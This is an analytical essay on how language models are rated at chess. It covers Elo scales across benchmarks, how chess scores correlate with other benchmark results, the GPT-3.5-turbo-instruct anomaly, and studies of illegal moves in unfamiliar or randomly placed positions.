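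Kolasani and colleagues added 35 points to each model's rating because the models always played Black, a slight disadvantage. Without that correction, o3's rating is 723, and the Elo formula gives the score a player of that strength should achieve against each level:

| Engine level | Engine's rating | Expected score | o3's actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 94% | 82% |
| 2 | 375 | 88% | 73% |
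| 3 | 500 | 78% | 76% |
| 4 | 625 | 64% | 68% |
| 5 | 750 | 46% | 72% |
| 10 | 1375 | 2% | 3% |

A single rating of 758 fits o3's results poorly. o3 did worse than expected against the weakest opponents and much better than expected against level 5. Its rating would be about 550 based only on the games against level 1 and about 950 based only on those against level 5. The usual calculation gives a margin of error of about 65 points either way, but it wrongly assumes that one rating can describe all the results.

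Time limits may explain some of this. OpenAI's reasoning models often failed to respond within ten minutes, and Kolasani and colleagues counted each of these failures as a loss in games against the engine. A timeout can happen as easily against a weak opponent as a strong one, so timeouts would lower scores that should be close to 100. Or the engine's lower levels may be less evenly spaced than its makers estimate. In either case, 758 is only a rough measure of how well o3 chooses moves.

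The figure is also from 2025. The *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, the test's public website, now combines a model's games against the random mover and the engine into one rating. The random mover's own rating comes from games against the engine. The leaderboard leaves the rating blank for a model that has won or lost every game, because no finite rating has an expected score of exactly 0 or 100 percent. Bhaskar and colleagues, who built Queen, rated three general-purpose models between 1822 and 2201 in October 2026. Their scale is different, so the gap of 1,100 points or more with o3 is inexact, but no plausible difference between the scales would make those models as weak as o3 was.

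### ChessArena and Game Arena

Other researchers have models play each other. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in more than 800 games with four modes of play, and separately tested basic understanding, move selection and puzzle solving. None of the models beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players rated around 1100, and some lost to random play.

Conference papers usually describe models that are some months old, which probably explains much of the contrast with the October ratings. In LLM CHESS, models that lost to the random mover nearly always lost because of invalid replies, so the defeats in ChessArena may not mean that the models' moves were worse than random ones.

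Liu and colleagues also gave extra chess training to Qwen3-8B, a small language model with about 8 billion parameters, and its performance came close to that of much larger reasoning models. Someone who saw only the score could not tell whether it came from chess training or from broad progress.

The best-known contest is Game Arena, run by Google's data-science platform Kaggle. It opened in August 2025 with a three-day exhibition tournament, in which o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final. In *LLM chess*, the chess columnist Luke McShane (2025) called the play "woeful" but noted that most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves, a big advance on two years earlier.

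McShane gives one game from the final in full. On its twelfth move, o3 moved a bishop and let Grok 4 take o3's queen. Four moves later, Grok 4 captured a pawn with its queen on a square where o3's knight could attack the queen and king at once. Grok 4 lost the queen and eventually the game. Both models had played a sensible opening, which he attributes to the amount of writing about popular openings in their training data.

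Winning a tournament shows only that a model was better than the others in it. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026), HKU SPACE's February repost of a Kaggle announcement, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess leaderboard. Kaggle added poker and Werewolf, a party game of bluffing, at the same time. Both test how a model handles hidden information, which chess cannot test because each player sees the whole board.

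### Why the ratings don't share one scale

Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, so the organisers of a rating list must set the scale, either by choosing a starting value or by including opponents whose ratings they already know. If models play only one another, their ratings show which models are ahead and by how much, but cannot be compared with human ratings.

Games against rated opponents help, but the rating scale then depends on the opponents. LLM CHESS uses the Chess.com scale, relying on the engine makers' estimates, while Bhaskar and colleagues used Lichess ratings. FIDE rates only people who play in its events.

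Gemini 3.1 Pro has received very different ratings in different tests. In July 2026 ChessBench rated it 1149, the highest of any model there, according to the blog post about that test. In April it ranked first among 265 models on the AI Chess Leaderboard, with a rating of 1869 (Doroshenko 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*). Bhaskar and colleagues rated it 2201 in October. If all three ratings were on one scale, the model as rated in October would be expected to score 99.8 percent against itself as rated in July.

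Changing a model's opponents does not improve its play that much. The tests use different scales, and they probably also have different rules on illegal moves and on how much a model may write before moving. On ChessBench, even the best model forfeits up to 8.5 percent of its games by making an illegal move, and some other leading models forfeit about a third. Estimating how much each factor contributes to the difference would require more detail about each test.

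Two models can be compared fairly if they played in the same test under the same settings. Comparisons between a model and a person are much less reliable. In one test, o3's average results could reasonably be described as those of an average Chess.com player, but it scored 72 percent against one engine level and 3 percent against another five levels higher, and it lost games by taking too long to reply to a server. The average player's results do not follow this pattern.

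### The case for testing models on chess

Chess still has advantages as a test. An engine can check an answer in moments, whereas grading an essay or a legal argument takes an expert or another language model, which may be wrong. Lesort and colleagues needed cheap scoring because they were studying software that finds the best prompt by trying many versions. Their whole study, with nine models and six methods, cost about $800. An engine can also measure how bad a wrong move is, although Lesort and colleagues' main score, like Epoch AI's, counts only exact matches.

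Researchers can also adjust the difficulty. Once o3 at medium effort had won all 48 of its games against the random mover, they could learn more about it by switching to an engine and raising the engine's level. For puzzles, Lesort and colleagues chose 1,118 from Lichess, rated 400 to 2800 and one to five moves long. A model had to get every move right, so one that found each move 80 percent of the time would solve only about a third of the five-move puzzles. The best model they tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved 55 percent of the half held out for testing, which left plenty of room for improvement.

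Researchers can also keep producing new chess positions, whereas many tests lose their value once their questions and answers leak into training data. Lichess's puzzles are public, and Lesort and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen some of them in training, but anyone can make a new set from more recent games. Epoch AI generates its positions itself. New positions prevent a model from remembering the answer, but a developer can still train a model on chess in general, as Liu and colleagues did with Qwen3-8B.

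Epoch AI says that "the broader significance of chess is low" but gives practical reasons for testing models on its chess puzzles. The puzzles plausibly involve spatial reasoning and planning, they are cheap to run because each usually takes a single request to a model, and models were far from perfect scores when the test came out. Epoch AI's modest view of chess seems about right, because Stockfish finds better moves than a chatbot and is free. A model's score therefore matters only as a sign of something else it can do.

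Epoch AI has built a companion test, *Mystery Game Puzzles*, that is meant to be harder for developers to prepare for. It also has 100 positions with one best move each, but they come from a variant of a well-known game that Epoch AI will not name, so developers would not know which game to train on.

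## How chess scores correlate with other scores across language models

Psychologists asked whether people who play chess better also do better on other mental tests. Researchers can also ask whether language models that play chess better do better on other benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. Anyone who treats a chess score as a sign of a model's general ability is assuming that better chess players do score higher on other benchmarks.

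### Correlations between benchmarks

Epoch AI compared language models' scores on 15 benchmarks, although its page also gives the number as 17. It used rank correlations, which compare the order in which two benchmarks place the models and ignore the gaps between scores. The median correlation was 0.73. Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and the median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

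Each correlation is based on few models, because most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks. Epoch AI kept a set of benchmarks in which every pair had at least five models in common. With five models, two unrelated tests would give a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12 percent of the time. The median over about a hundred pairs is much less affected by chance than the correlation for any single pair, which deserves little trust.

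Epoch AI's comparison is good evidence that the abilities of language models tend to rise and fall together. But it reports medians and ranges, with no separate figure for chess puzzles, so it doesn't show how closely chess follows the rest.

### An index that includes chess

Because the correlations were so high, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test, since it is supposed to reflect a broad ability that helps with many tasks. The formula, which Epoch AI fits to all the scores at once, is

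expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. This is the Elo formula in another form, with the benchmark as an opponent of fixed strength. The scale is arbitrary, as in chess, and Epoch AI sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

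In Epoch AI's comparison, the correlations between the index and individual benchmarks ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. These figures are partly circular because the index is calculated from those benchmarks. Epoch AI lists 59 benchmarks behind the current index, including Chess Puzzles and its companion, Mystery Game Puzzles.

How much does the circularity matter? Suppose, with invented numbers, that chess scores had nothing to do with any other test, and that the other tests correlated with one another at 0.73. In a plain average of four tests, chess would still correlate with the average at

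1 / √(1 + 3 + 6 × 0.73) ≈ 0.35

simply because it is a quarter of the average. With eight tests the figure would be 0.16. The real index is more complicated than a plain average, but the number of scores per model is about right. Epoch AI requires at least four, and an earlier version of the index had 1,123 scores for 147 models, or fewer than eight each. To measure the link properly, someone would have to recompute the index without chess.

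The correlation also depends on which systems are included. Every model in the index is general-purpose or close to it. Stockfish, a chess engine, would score 100 percent on Chess Puzzles, whose answers it supplied, but could not attempt most of the other benchmarks. Including chess engines would sharply reduce the correlation between chess and other scores.

### Which other tests chess resembles

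An exploratory analysis posted online in 2026 grouped the benchmarks in Epoch AI's data using only models' scores. For each benchmark, the analyst converted every model's score to the number of standard deviations above or below the average of the models tested on it. The analyst then measured the distance between two benchmarks as the average gap between a model's standardised scores on them, across the models tested on both. The data began with 577 models and 50 benchmarks, and 27 benchmarks had enough overlap in the models tested to keep.

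Three different clustering methods worked best with four groups, and all three put chess puzzles in the same one. Its other members were tests of practical work:

- fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified)
- managing tasks through a command line (Terminal-Bench)
- building websites that people then judge (WebDev Arena)
- office and professional tasks (GDPval)
- tasks that take many steps across several tools (APEX-Agents)

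The analyst could not guess beforehand whether chess would be grouped with coding, mathematics or computer use, and suggested that the tests in this group all require a model to think several steps ahead. That is plausible, but the analyst called the work a rough first pass and did not expect the groups to last. Many pairs of benchmarks had only a few models in common, and the three methods grouped other tests differently. One of the four groups seemed to consist of tests that did not fit elsewhere, and a test of guessing where a photograph was taken was grouped with hard science questions for no obvious reason.

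Another weakness of the method is that a model's standardised score depends on which other models took the test. The same model could be well above average on a benchmark that goes back to 2023 and below average on one that only the newest models have taken, so two tests of the same ability could look far apart. The analyst's first attempt filled in missing scores with averages, and it mostly grouped benchmarks by when they came out. The final version doesn't fill in scores, but it still compares benchmarks taken by different sets of models. Epoch AI published its chess puzzles in December 2025, and several of the work tests are of similar age, which may partly explain why the puzzles and the work tests ended up close together.

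Psychologists use factor analysis, the method behind g, to estimate how many underlying abilities are needed to account for a set of correlations. For language models, the estimate is often one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten common benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 percent for g in people. A 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, summarised in Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), found a dominant factor that accounted for about 66 percent of the variance across 591 models. They thought this factor resembled acquired knowledge more than fluid reasoning.

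Other analyses find more than one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the earliest, a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues of 29 models on 34 tasks. The largest factor was comprehension, which correlated at 0.51 with a separate reasoning factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one component that explained about half the variance and a weak second one. Models high on the second component were good at operating computers but poor at vision and the hardest mathematics, and the five that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

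None of these analyses gives a figure for chess. Chess is missing from the main weights on both of Epoch AI's components, probably because that work predates Epoch's chess puzzles. The rough clustering is therefore the best available hint about where chess belongs, though a weak one.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for a dominant factor, and which one is correct matters for chess. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve each one.

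A chess score would be a good proxy in the deep world. In the contingent world, it would be a proxy only while developers improved chess and the other abilities at similar rates, and would stop being one as soon as a developer neglected chess. Epoch AI regards the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It suggests testing models on an unusual task they have not trained for and checking whether the scores still follow the main component. Ordinary chess is a poor choice for this test because people have written so much about it.

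### Why 0.73 cannot be compared with 0.24

Epoch AI's 0.73 is a typical correlation between any two benchmarks, whereas the 0.24 that Burgoyne and colleagues found in people is a correlation between chess and mental tests. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that abilities are much more strongly correlated in machines than in people. A larger problem with the comparison is that models released years apart differ on almost everything.

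Similarly, in a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Among the ten-year-olds alone, the correlation nearly disappears. IQ tests deal with this by comparing people with others their own age, but benchmark scores usually aren't adjusted for a model's release date.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a model's score on any test is the sum of two parts, one reflecting progress that all the tests share and one specific to that test. If the parts are independent, the correlation between two tests is

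r = shared variance / (shared variance + specific variance)

Suppose that among models from many different years, the shared variance is 9 and the specific variance is 1. Then r is 9/10, or 0.9. Models released in a single season have benefited from about the same progress, so suppose their shared variance is 0.25 and the specific variance is still 1. Then r is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. The tests are identical in both cases and only the choice of models differs, so the drop in r is another example of range restriction.

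Epoch AI also gives this warning about its own figures. One of its benchmarks, METR Time Horizons, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and Epoch AI cautions that models so far apart will rank similarly on almost any test. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, a window narrow enough that rankings may well differ from test to test.

Chess ratings and other scores have both risen over time, so they would correlate across models even if nothing else connected them. In the original LLM CHESS study, the best model, o3, was rated 758. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 led the test's leaderboard with 1532, according to the newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest*, though the leaderboard now calculates ratings a little differently. Epoch AI put o3 at 147 on its index in April 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro at about 159 in March 2026.

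The pattern also appears in informal tests. In *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess*, an amateur rated 2100 on Lichess played a range of models, and every model that survived 15 moves had been released in the previous two months.

Krakauer checked how correlations change when models are grouped by release date. He used four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and coding, with no chess:

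| Models released | Number of models | Average correlation | Variance in the main component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The drop to 0.43 is what we would expect among models of similar strength if the release-date argument is right, but four models are far too few to establish it, as Krakauer says. By then the best models were also close to full marks on some of the tests, so their scores on those tests could differ only slightly.

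The eight models behind the 0.90 correlation came out within 13 months, so scores can correlate closely without the long span of release dates in the invented example. Models also differ in general strength because companies release small, cheap models alongside large ones, and in that period the gap between the weakest and strongest was wide. A wide range of overall ability inflates a correlation, whatever the source of that range.

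A standard way to allow for date is a partial correlation, which estimates the link between two measures among models of the same age. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that chess and another test correlate at 0.73 and that each correlates with release date at 0.8. The partial correlation is

(0.73 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.25

Removing the effect of date makes the comparison with the human figure fairer. It may also overcorrect, because newer models really are more capable and the adjustment removes some of that difference too.

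Given two models from unknown years, the uncorrected correlation suggests that the one that plays better chess is probably also better at mathematics and coding. But release dates would allow much the same prediction and are easy to look up. A chess score is worth using as a proxy if it helps to distinguish between models of about the same age and size.

### Chess and programming among models of one season

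Kolasani and colleagues come closest to comparing models from the same period. They compared models' ratings from games against a chess engine with the same models' scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The correlation was 0.686, which they call moderately strong and take as a sign that their benchmark, LLM CHESS, draws on reasoning. With a p-value of 0.0888, the correlation is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

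The paper does not state the sample size, but a correlation of 0.686 would give the reported p-value with seven data points. The 95 percent interval would then run from about −0.14 to 0.95, which is compatible with both no correlation and a nearly perfect one.

The seven points come from the only four models that played the engine: o3, Grok 3 Mini, o4-mini and o3-mini. The last two appear three times each, at low, medium and high reasoning effort, the setting for how much text a model writes before it answers. All four came out between January and April 2025, so release date can explain little of the correlation, but effort can explain a good deal of it. Against the engine's weakest level, o3-mini scored 11 percent at low effort, 40 at medium and 68 at high. If more effort also improves its programming, its chess and programming scores will rise together even though the model is the same.

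That still suggests that chess and programming both benefit from working through a problem at length. It is weaker evidence that, of two different models, the better chess player is also the better programmer.

A correlation also doesn't show how good models are at either task, because they could rank in the same order on two tests while being experts at one and average at the other. OpenAI's o1 earned a rating of 1673 on the programming site Codeforces, better than 89 percent of its competitors, while o3, a later and generally stronger model, was only a little better at chess than the average Chess.com user. That combination would be unusual in a person. Kolasani and colleagues conclude that models had a striking weakness in chess compared with mathematics and coding. The models' timeouts and invalid replies exaggerated this weakness, and chess ratings have risen a long way since, but the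 finding was fair for its time.

### The old model that outplayed its successors

GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is an exception to the pattern that newer models play better chess. OpenAI released it in September 2023, and it continues text instead of holding a conversation. Slatton (2023) reported that it played at about 1800. It readily beat a level of Stockfish that he put at 1700, lost respectably to one at 2000, and never tried an illegal move. He had earlier tried to build a 1000-rated player from the chat version of GPT-4, using detailed prompts and descriptions of the board, but it lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead.

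GPT-4 was the much stronger model in general. On a scale that Krakauer derived from five benchmarks, with 0 for the weakest model in his sample and 100 for the strongest, GPT-4 scored 58 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, a chat model closely related to the chess-playing model, scored 14. In LLM CHESS, four versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo failed to complete any games because they kept giving invalid replies. GPT-3.5-Turbo and the chess-playing model therefore differed enormously at chess, though their general ability was presumably similar. The different test formats account for some of that gap, but probably not most of it.

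The anomaly lasted for more than a year. In November 2024 a blogger who writes as Dynomight had 13 language models play Stockfish at its lowest setting, and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was far ahead of all the others, including newer ones. Dynomight considered four explanations:

- Training a model to follow instructions and hold conversations destroys a skill that it had picked up from raw text.
- OpenAI had trained this model on more chess games than other models.
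- Something about its internal design suited chess.
- Different kinds of training data compete, so that a model with relatively more of other material learns less chess.

The evidence favours a combination of the first two explanations. Willison (2024) pointed to an appendix in a December 2023 OpenAI paper, which says that GPT-4's training data included chess games, but only those between players rated 1800 or higher. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was probably trained on similar data, though the paper does not say so. This would explain why, as Willison noted, no other company's model had shown any talent for chess at that point.

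Chess data cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT-4 was trained on those games and its chat version still played terribly. Dynomight's later experiments suggest that the chat format mostly keeps models from using their chess skill rather than removing it. A chat model played much better when the prompt included a few examples and asked it to repeat all the earlier moves before choosing the next one. Willison found these results more convincing than those from extra training.

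The choice of training games also affects how well the model's 1800 rating indicates its ability outside chess. Carlini (2023) observed in *Playing chess with large language models* that, until the week the model appeared, a machine-learning model had to be designed explicitly for games to be good at chess. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was not a chess program, but if OpenAI did give it a collection of games filtered for strong players, it had something close to special chess training, and its rating reflects that decision more than its ability in other fields.

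Newer models have overtaken it. The leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* gave Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a rating of 2243 after 13 games, with a 95 percent interval from 2038 to 2449. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 2178 after 18 games, close to the 2201 that Bhaskar and colleagues gave it on the Lichess scale. Slatton's figure of 1800 is based on rough ratings for Stockfish's levels, so it is not strictly comparable, but both models' intervals begin well above 1800.

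GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct also played six games in April 2026 against Maia-1900, a program that imitates players rated about 1900. It lost three and drew three, which under the Elo formula would put it about 190 points below Maia-1900. This estimate is rough because all three draws ended by repetition on move 45, so they may well have been the same game played three times. It is consistent with a strength of about 1700 or 1800.

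The 2023 model's rating is still respectable by current standards. GPT-5.6-Luna, which Bhaskar and colleagues tested in October 2026, was rated only 1822. Someone judging by chess alone might have thought the two models were equally capable, although the 2026 model is far better at nearly everything else.

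## Experiments with familiar and unfamiliar positions

Language models are trained on more chess writing than anyone could read in a lifetime, and much of it is about openings, the first ten or so moves of a game. Their play reflects this training. Almost all the games in the first Game Arena tournament began with the Sicilian Defence, as Luke McShane noted in The Spectator, but the models blundered later in the games.

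A model can find a good opening move by remembering what masters play or by working out what the pieces can do. Both methods may lead to the same move, so a well-known position does not show which one the model used. Positions that nobody has written about are a better test, because a model that relies on memory should play much worse in them, while one that has learned how the game works should at least make legal moves.

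### Three sets of 500 positions

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested general-purpose models on three sets of 500 positions:

- common openings, each of which occurs at least 1,000 times in a Lichess database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players
- random-move positions, which a program reached by making ten random legal moves for each side from the start, and which never occur in that database
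- random placements, for which a program put both kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares

A position reached by random moves looks like a strange opening, with nearly all the pieces still on the board. A position made by placing pieces at random doesn't resemble anything that comes up in play, though each side has one king and no pawns stand on impossible squares.

Each model received the position in FEN notation and had to reply with one move and a justification of at most three sentences. Stockfish measured the centipawn loss, which Pleiss and colleagues capped at 1,000, or ten pawns. Illegal moves and replies with no readable move also scored 1,000.

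The two newest models in the study gave these results:

| Positions | Illegal moves, Claude Opus 4.6 | Illegal moves, Gemini 3 Flash | Loss per legal move, Claude | Loss per legal move, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common openings | 2.2% | 0.2% | 13 | 12 |
| Random moves | 17.0% | 8.2% | 318 | 136 |
| Random placements | 72.0% | 51.6% | 392 | 439 |

The paper's average losses include the illegal moves. Each of those adds exactly 1,000, so the loss per legal move in the table comes from

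loss per legal move = (average loss − 1,000 × illegal share) / (1 − illegal share)

For Claude on the random-move positions, the average loss was 434.1, which gives (434.1 − 170) / 0.83, or about 318.

In common openings, both models lost about an eighth of a pawn per legal move, which is good play. After ten random moves by each side, a typical legal move by Claude lost more than the value of a knight.

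Pleiss and colleagues also tested three generations of OpenAI's models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5. Over two and a half years, the models improved mostly in positions that people write about. In common openings, the average loss fell by about 70 percent from each generation to the next. On random placements, it fell by 9 percent and then by 6. With little or no reasoning, none of the three did better on random placements than a program that picks legal moves at random, even counting only the models' legal moves.

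### Why illegal moves are better evidence than weak ones

A weak move in an unfamiliar position may only mean that the position is hard. Leela Chess Zero, given two seconds per position, lost an average of 4 to 54 centipawns depending on the set, so the three sets were not equally hard even for an engine. People would probably also choose worse moves in random positions, and Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that their results on move quality cannot separate unfamiliarity from difficulty.

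The rules, by contrast, are the same in every position. To tell whether a move is legal, a player has to find the piece, see that it can reach the square, and make sure that the move won't leave the player's own king under attack. This takes a limited number of steps and no judgement, so someone who has learned the procedure should be slower in an unfamiliar position but should not break the rules more often. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment by Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan in which expert and novice players had to spot double checks, where two pieces attack the king at once. Showing the pieces as letters instead of the usual symbols slowed the players down, but both groups still made errors less than 1 percent of the time.

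The argument is good, but it rests on the doubtful assumption that legal moves are equally easy to find in every position. The side to move is in check in 54 percent of the random placements, compared with 0.4 percent of the common openings. A player in check must get out of it immediately, so most otherwise legal moves are illegal. In one example, White is in check and has a pawn one step from promotion. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn, and GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting captured with a knight, but neither move got White out of check.

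Depending on the model, positions like this account for 57 to 97 percent of illegal moves on random placements, so much of the jump in the table comes from one kind of oversight. Unfamiliarity still matters when the model is not in check. In those cases, GPT-4o's illegal-move rate was 32.7 percent on random-move positions and 51.7 percent on random placements.

### How far the illegal-move rates can be trusted

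Claude's illegal-move rate of 72.0 percent is too high for another reason. Anthropic's interface requires a limit on the length of a reply, and Pleiss and colleagues set it at 1,024 tokens, far more than one move and three sentences need. On 200 of the 500 random placements, Claude ignored the instructions and reasoned in ordinary prose until it reached the limit. Almost all of these replies counted as illegal moves, although being cut off mid-reasoning doesn't show that a model doesn't know the rules. Without these 200 replies, the rate is 54.3 percent, close to Gemini's. The remaining positions may be easier than the excluded ones, so 54.3 percent may be too low.

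That applies to the whole table, because Pleiss and colleagues ran both models at their lowest reasoning settings. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made no illegal moves on the random-move positions, but about 12 percent of its moves on the random placements were illegal. Nearly all of these came when it was in check, and otherwise about 1 percent of its moves were illegal. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the model lacks a general grasp of the rules, though missing one check in five is still a serious failure.

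The three sets differ in more than familiarity. In the random placements, each player has about 24 points of pieces, compared with 39 in the openings, and the number of legal moves varies far more. Unusual FEN text may also be harder for a model to read because it breaks into less familiar fragments. Pleiss and colleagues argue that making a position unfamiliar always makes it structurally odd. But they suggest a fairer test that would match rare positions that can arise in real games to common ones on material and number of legal moves.

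Results for stronger models released since then come from other tests. Epoch AI's puzzles, taken from games that begin with six random moves a side, resemble the random-move positions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 64 percent of them in July 2026, though it was allowed far more reasoning. Results from whole games also suggest that newer models break the rules less often. The blog post about *ChessBench* gives July figures for "coherence", the share of a model's moves that are legal multiplied by the share of its games without an illegal move. GPT-5.4 led with 0.915, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.810.

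Illegal moves, the post's explanation for the models' low ratings, cannot be the whole explanation, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating, 1149, while GPT-5.4 was fourth with 1029. *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) reports that by late October, ChessBench rated GPT-6 Astra at 1745 at its "XHigh" reasoning setting, almost 600 points above July's leader. Remembered openings could hardly produce a gain that size, because most games leave them after a dozen moves. But games rarely reach anything as odd as a random placement of pieces, so the rating does not show how Astra would do on one.

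### Chess masters and random boards

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon studied what chess masters know by showing positions to a master, a strong club player and a beginner for five seconds each, then asking them to rebuild each position from memory. With positions from the middle of real games, which had about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, all three placed only a few correctly.

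The master evidently did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that he recognised familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, and remembered each one as a single item. A random board has few such groups.

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Rapidly Presented Random Chess Positions is a Function of Skill*, reviewed later experiments and found that stronger players also recall random boards better, though their advantage is much smaller than on real positions. Someone who knows tens of thousands of patterns will find a few on any board by chance.

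The language models' results look similar to those of human chess players. In both cases, a skill that is impressive on positions from real games shrinks when the pieces are placed at random, which suggests that it depends on stored patterns. A steep drop is therefore not a sign of a lack of intelligence or of something peculiar to machines.

The comparison does not hold for knowledge of the rules. A master who remembers only four pieces from a random board still knows how a knight moves. The human experiments tested memory of a position that the players could no longer see, whereas the models were given the position as text when they chose a move. A matching human test would ask players to pick a legal move on a random board they can see. Pleiss and colleagues did not run this test but recommend it for future work. A master with one second to move might well overlook a check, but it is hard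 to believe that one would play an illegal move half the time.

### Networks trained only on chess

The illegal moves might come from the design of language models or from how little chess they are trained on. Researchers can examine this by training transformers, the type of network behind language models, only on chess.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained one on more than 500 million positions, each labelled with the best move according to Stockfish. They first removed every position with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three white queens, and every position where a player has two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such boards arise only after a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece. The researchers then tested the network on the kinds of board they had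 removed, and on others:

| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network did not search or write any reasoning, and nothing in its program forced its moves to be legal. It still played legal moves on almost all the boards it had never seen, although its moves were much worse. Matching Stockfish's first choice is a harsh standard on shuffled starting positions, where several moves are about equally good. The blog post about ChessBench attributes language models' illegal moves to their architecture, not to a lack of data. This network is good evidence against that, because it has the same general architecture and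 learned the rules from data.

The positions with up to 15 knights are weaker evidence about random placements. Black has only a king in them, so White is never in check, and being in check was the most common cause of errors for the general-purpose models.

Playing strength seems to transfer less well than knowledge of the rules. Fischer random chess shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, which makes memorised openings useless. A chess transformer in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) had a rating of 2054 in fast games of ordinary chess on Lichess, but 1539 against other programs in the shuffled version. Lichess rates the two games separately, so the gap of 515 points is only a rough measure of the difference in strength.

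Training on chess material can improve a language model's chess. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, gave several models 300 puzzles in which the player can force checkmate in one, two or three moves. RedPajama, a general model with 3 billion parameters, found a correct move in 1.2 percent of the puzzle positions. ChessGPT, the same model after further training on games, puzzles, annotations and chess websites, found one in 27.9 percent. The share of moves that were legal rose from 19.3 percent for RedPajama to 83.7 percent for ChessGPT.

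Training directly on best moves worked much better than training on text. Tang's own model, KinGPT, has 25 million parameters, 120 times fewer than ChessGPT, and was trained only on 13.4 million positions paired with their best moves, almost all from puzzles. It found a correct move 84.6 percent of the time and almost always played legally. Tang had removed the test positions from the training data, but they came from the same Lichess collection, so KinGPT was tested on the kind of position it had been trained on.

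Another version of KinGPT, trained on 54,681 positions from Stockfish's games against itself, found 2.2 percent of the moves and played legal moves only 28.3 percent of the time. Tang concludes that the kind of position in the training data largely determines whether a model plays legally. But that version also had about 240 times fewer training positions, which could explain the gap just as well.

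### ChessQA's five levels

A person usually learns the rules of chess first, then common patterns, then how to calculate, and only much later how to explain a position to others. Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), in *ChessQA*, built a test of 3,500 questions on this pattern:

| Level | Questions | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1,100 | List the legal moves, say which piece gives check, or update the board after up to 15 moves |
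| Motifs | 600 | Find patterns such as pins and forks |
| Short tactics | 900 | Find the first move of a puzzle |
| Position judgement | 500 | Choose which of five scores is closest to the engine's |
| Semantic | 400 | Choose which of four human comments fits the move just played |

GPT-5 with reasoning scored 79.3 percent overall, the highest of the 15 models. It scored 97 percent on the structural questions but only 40 percent on position judgement, where guessing would score 20 percent. If every question counts equally, it answered about four-fifths of the remaining questions correctly. Without reasoning, it scored 44.0 percent overall. The other models were far behind. Some models were tested both with and without reasoning, making 23 runs in total, and only four of these passed 50 percent.

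The 97 percent result is another reason to doubt that GPT-5 has a general problem with the rules. The structural questions use positions from ordinary puzzles and games, and GPT-5 could nearly always read those boards and list the legal moves. It did badly at judging who was winning. People show the same gap between knowing the game and playing it well. A beginner who has just learned the rules would do well on the first level and badly on the fourth.

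Short tactics, a middle level, was the hardest, with a mean score of 17.4 percent. Comparing levels directly is unfair, since guessing earns 25 percent on the semantic questions and far less on a puzzle. Still, the semantic level was not the hardest, although it is supposed to be the most advanced. Choosing the right comment is easier than writing one, because the wording can give clues. Wen and colleagues tried to remove these clues by including wrong comments that used the same chess terms or described similar positions.

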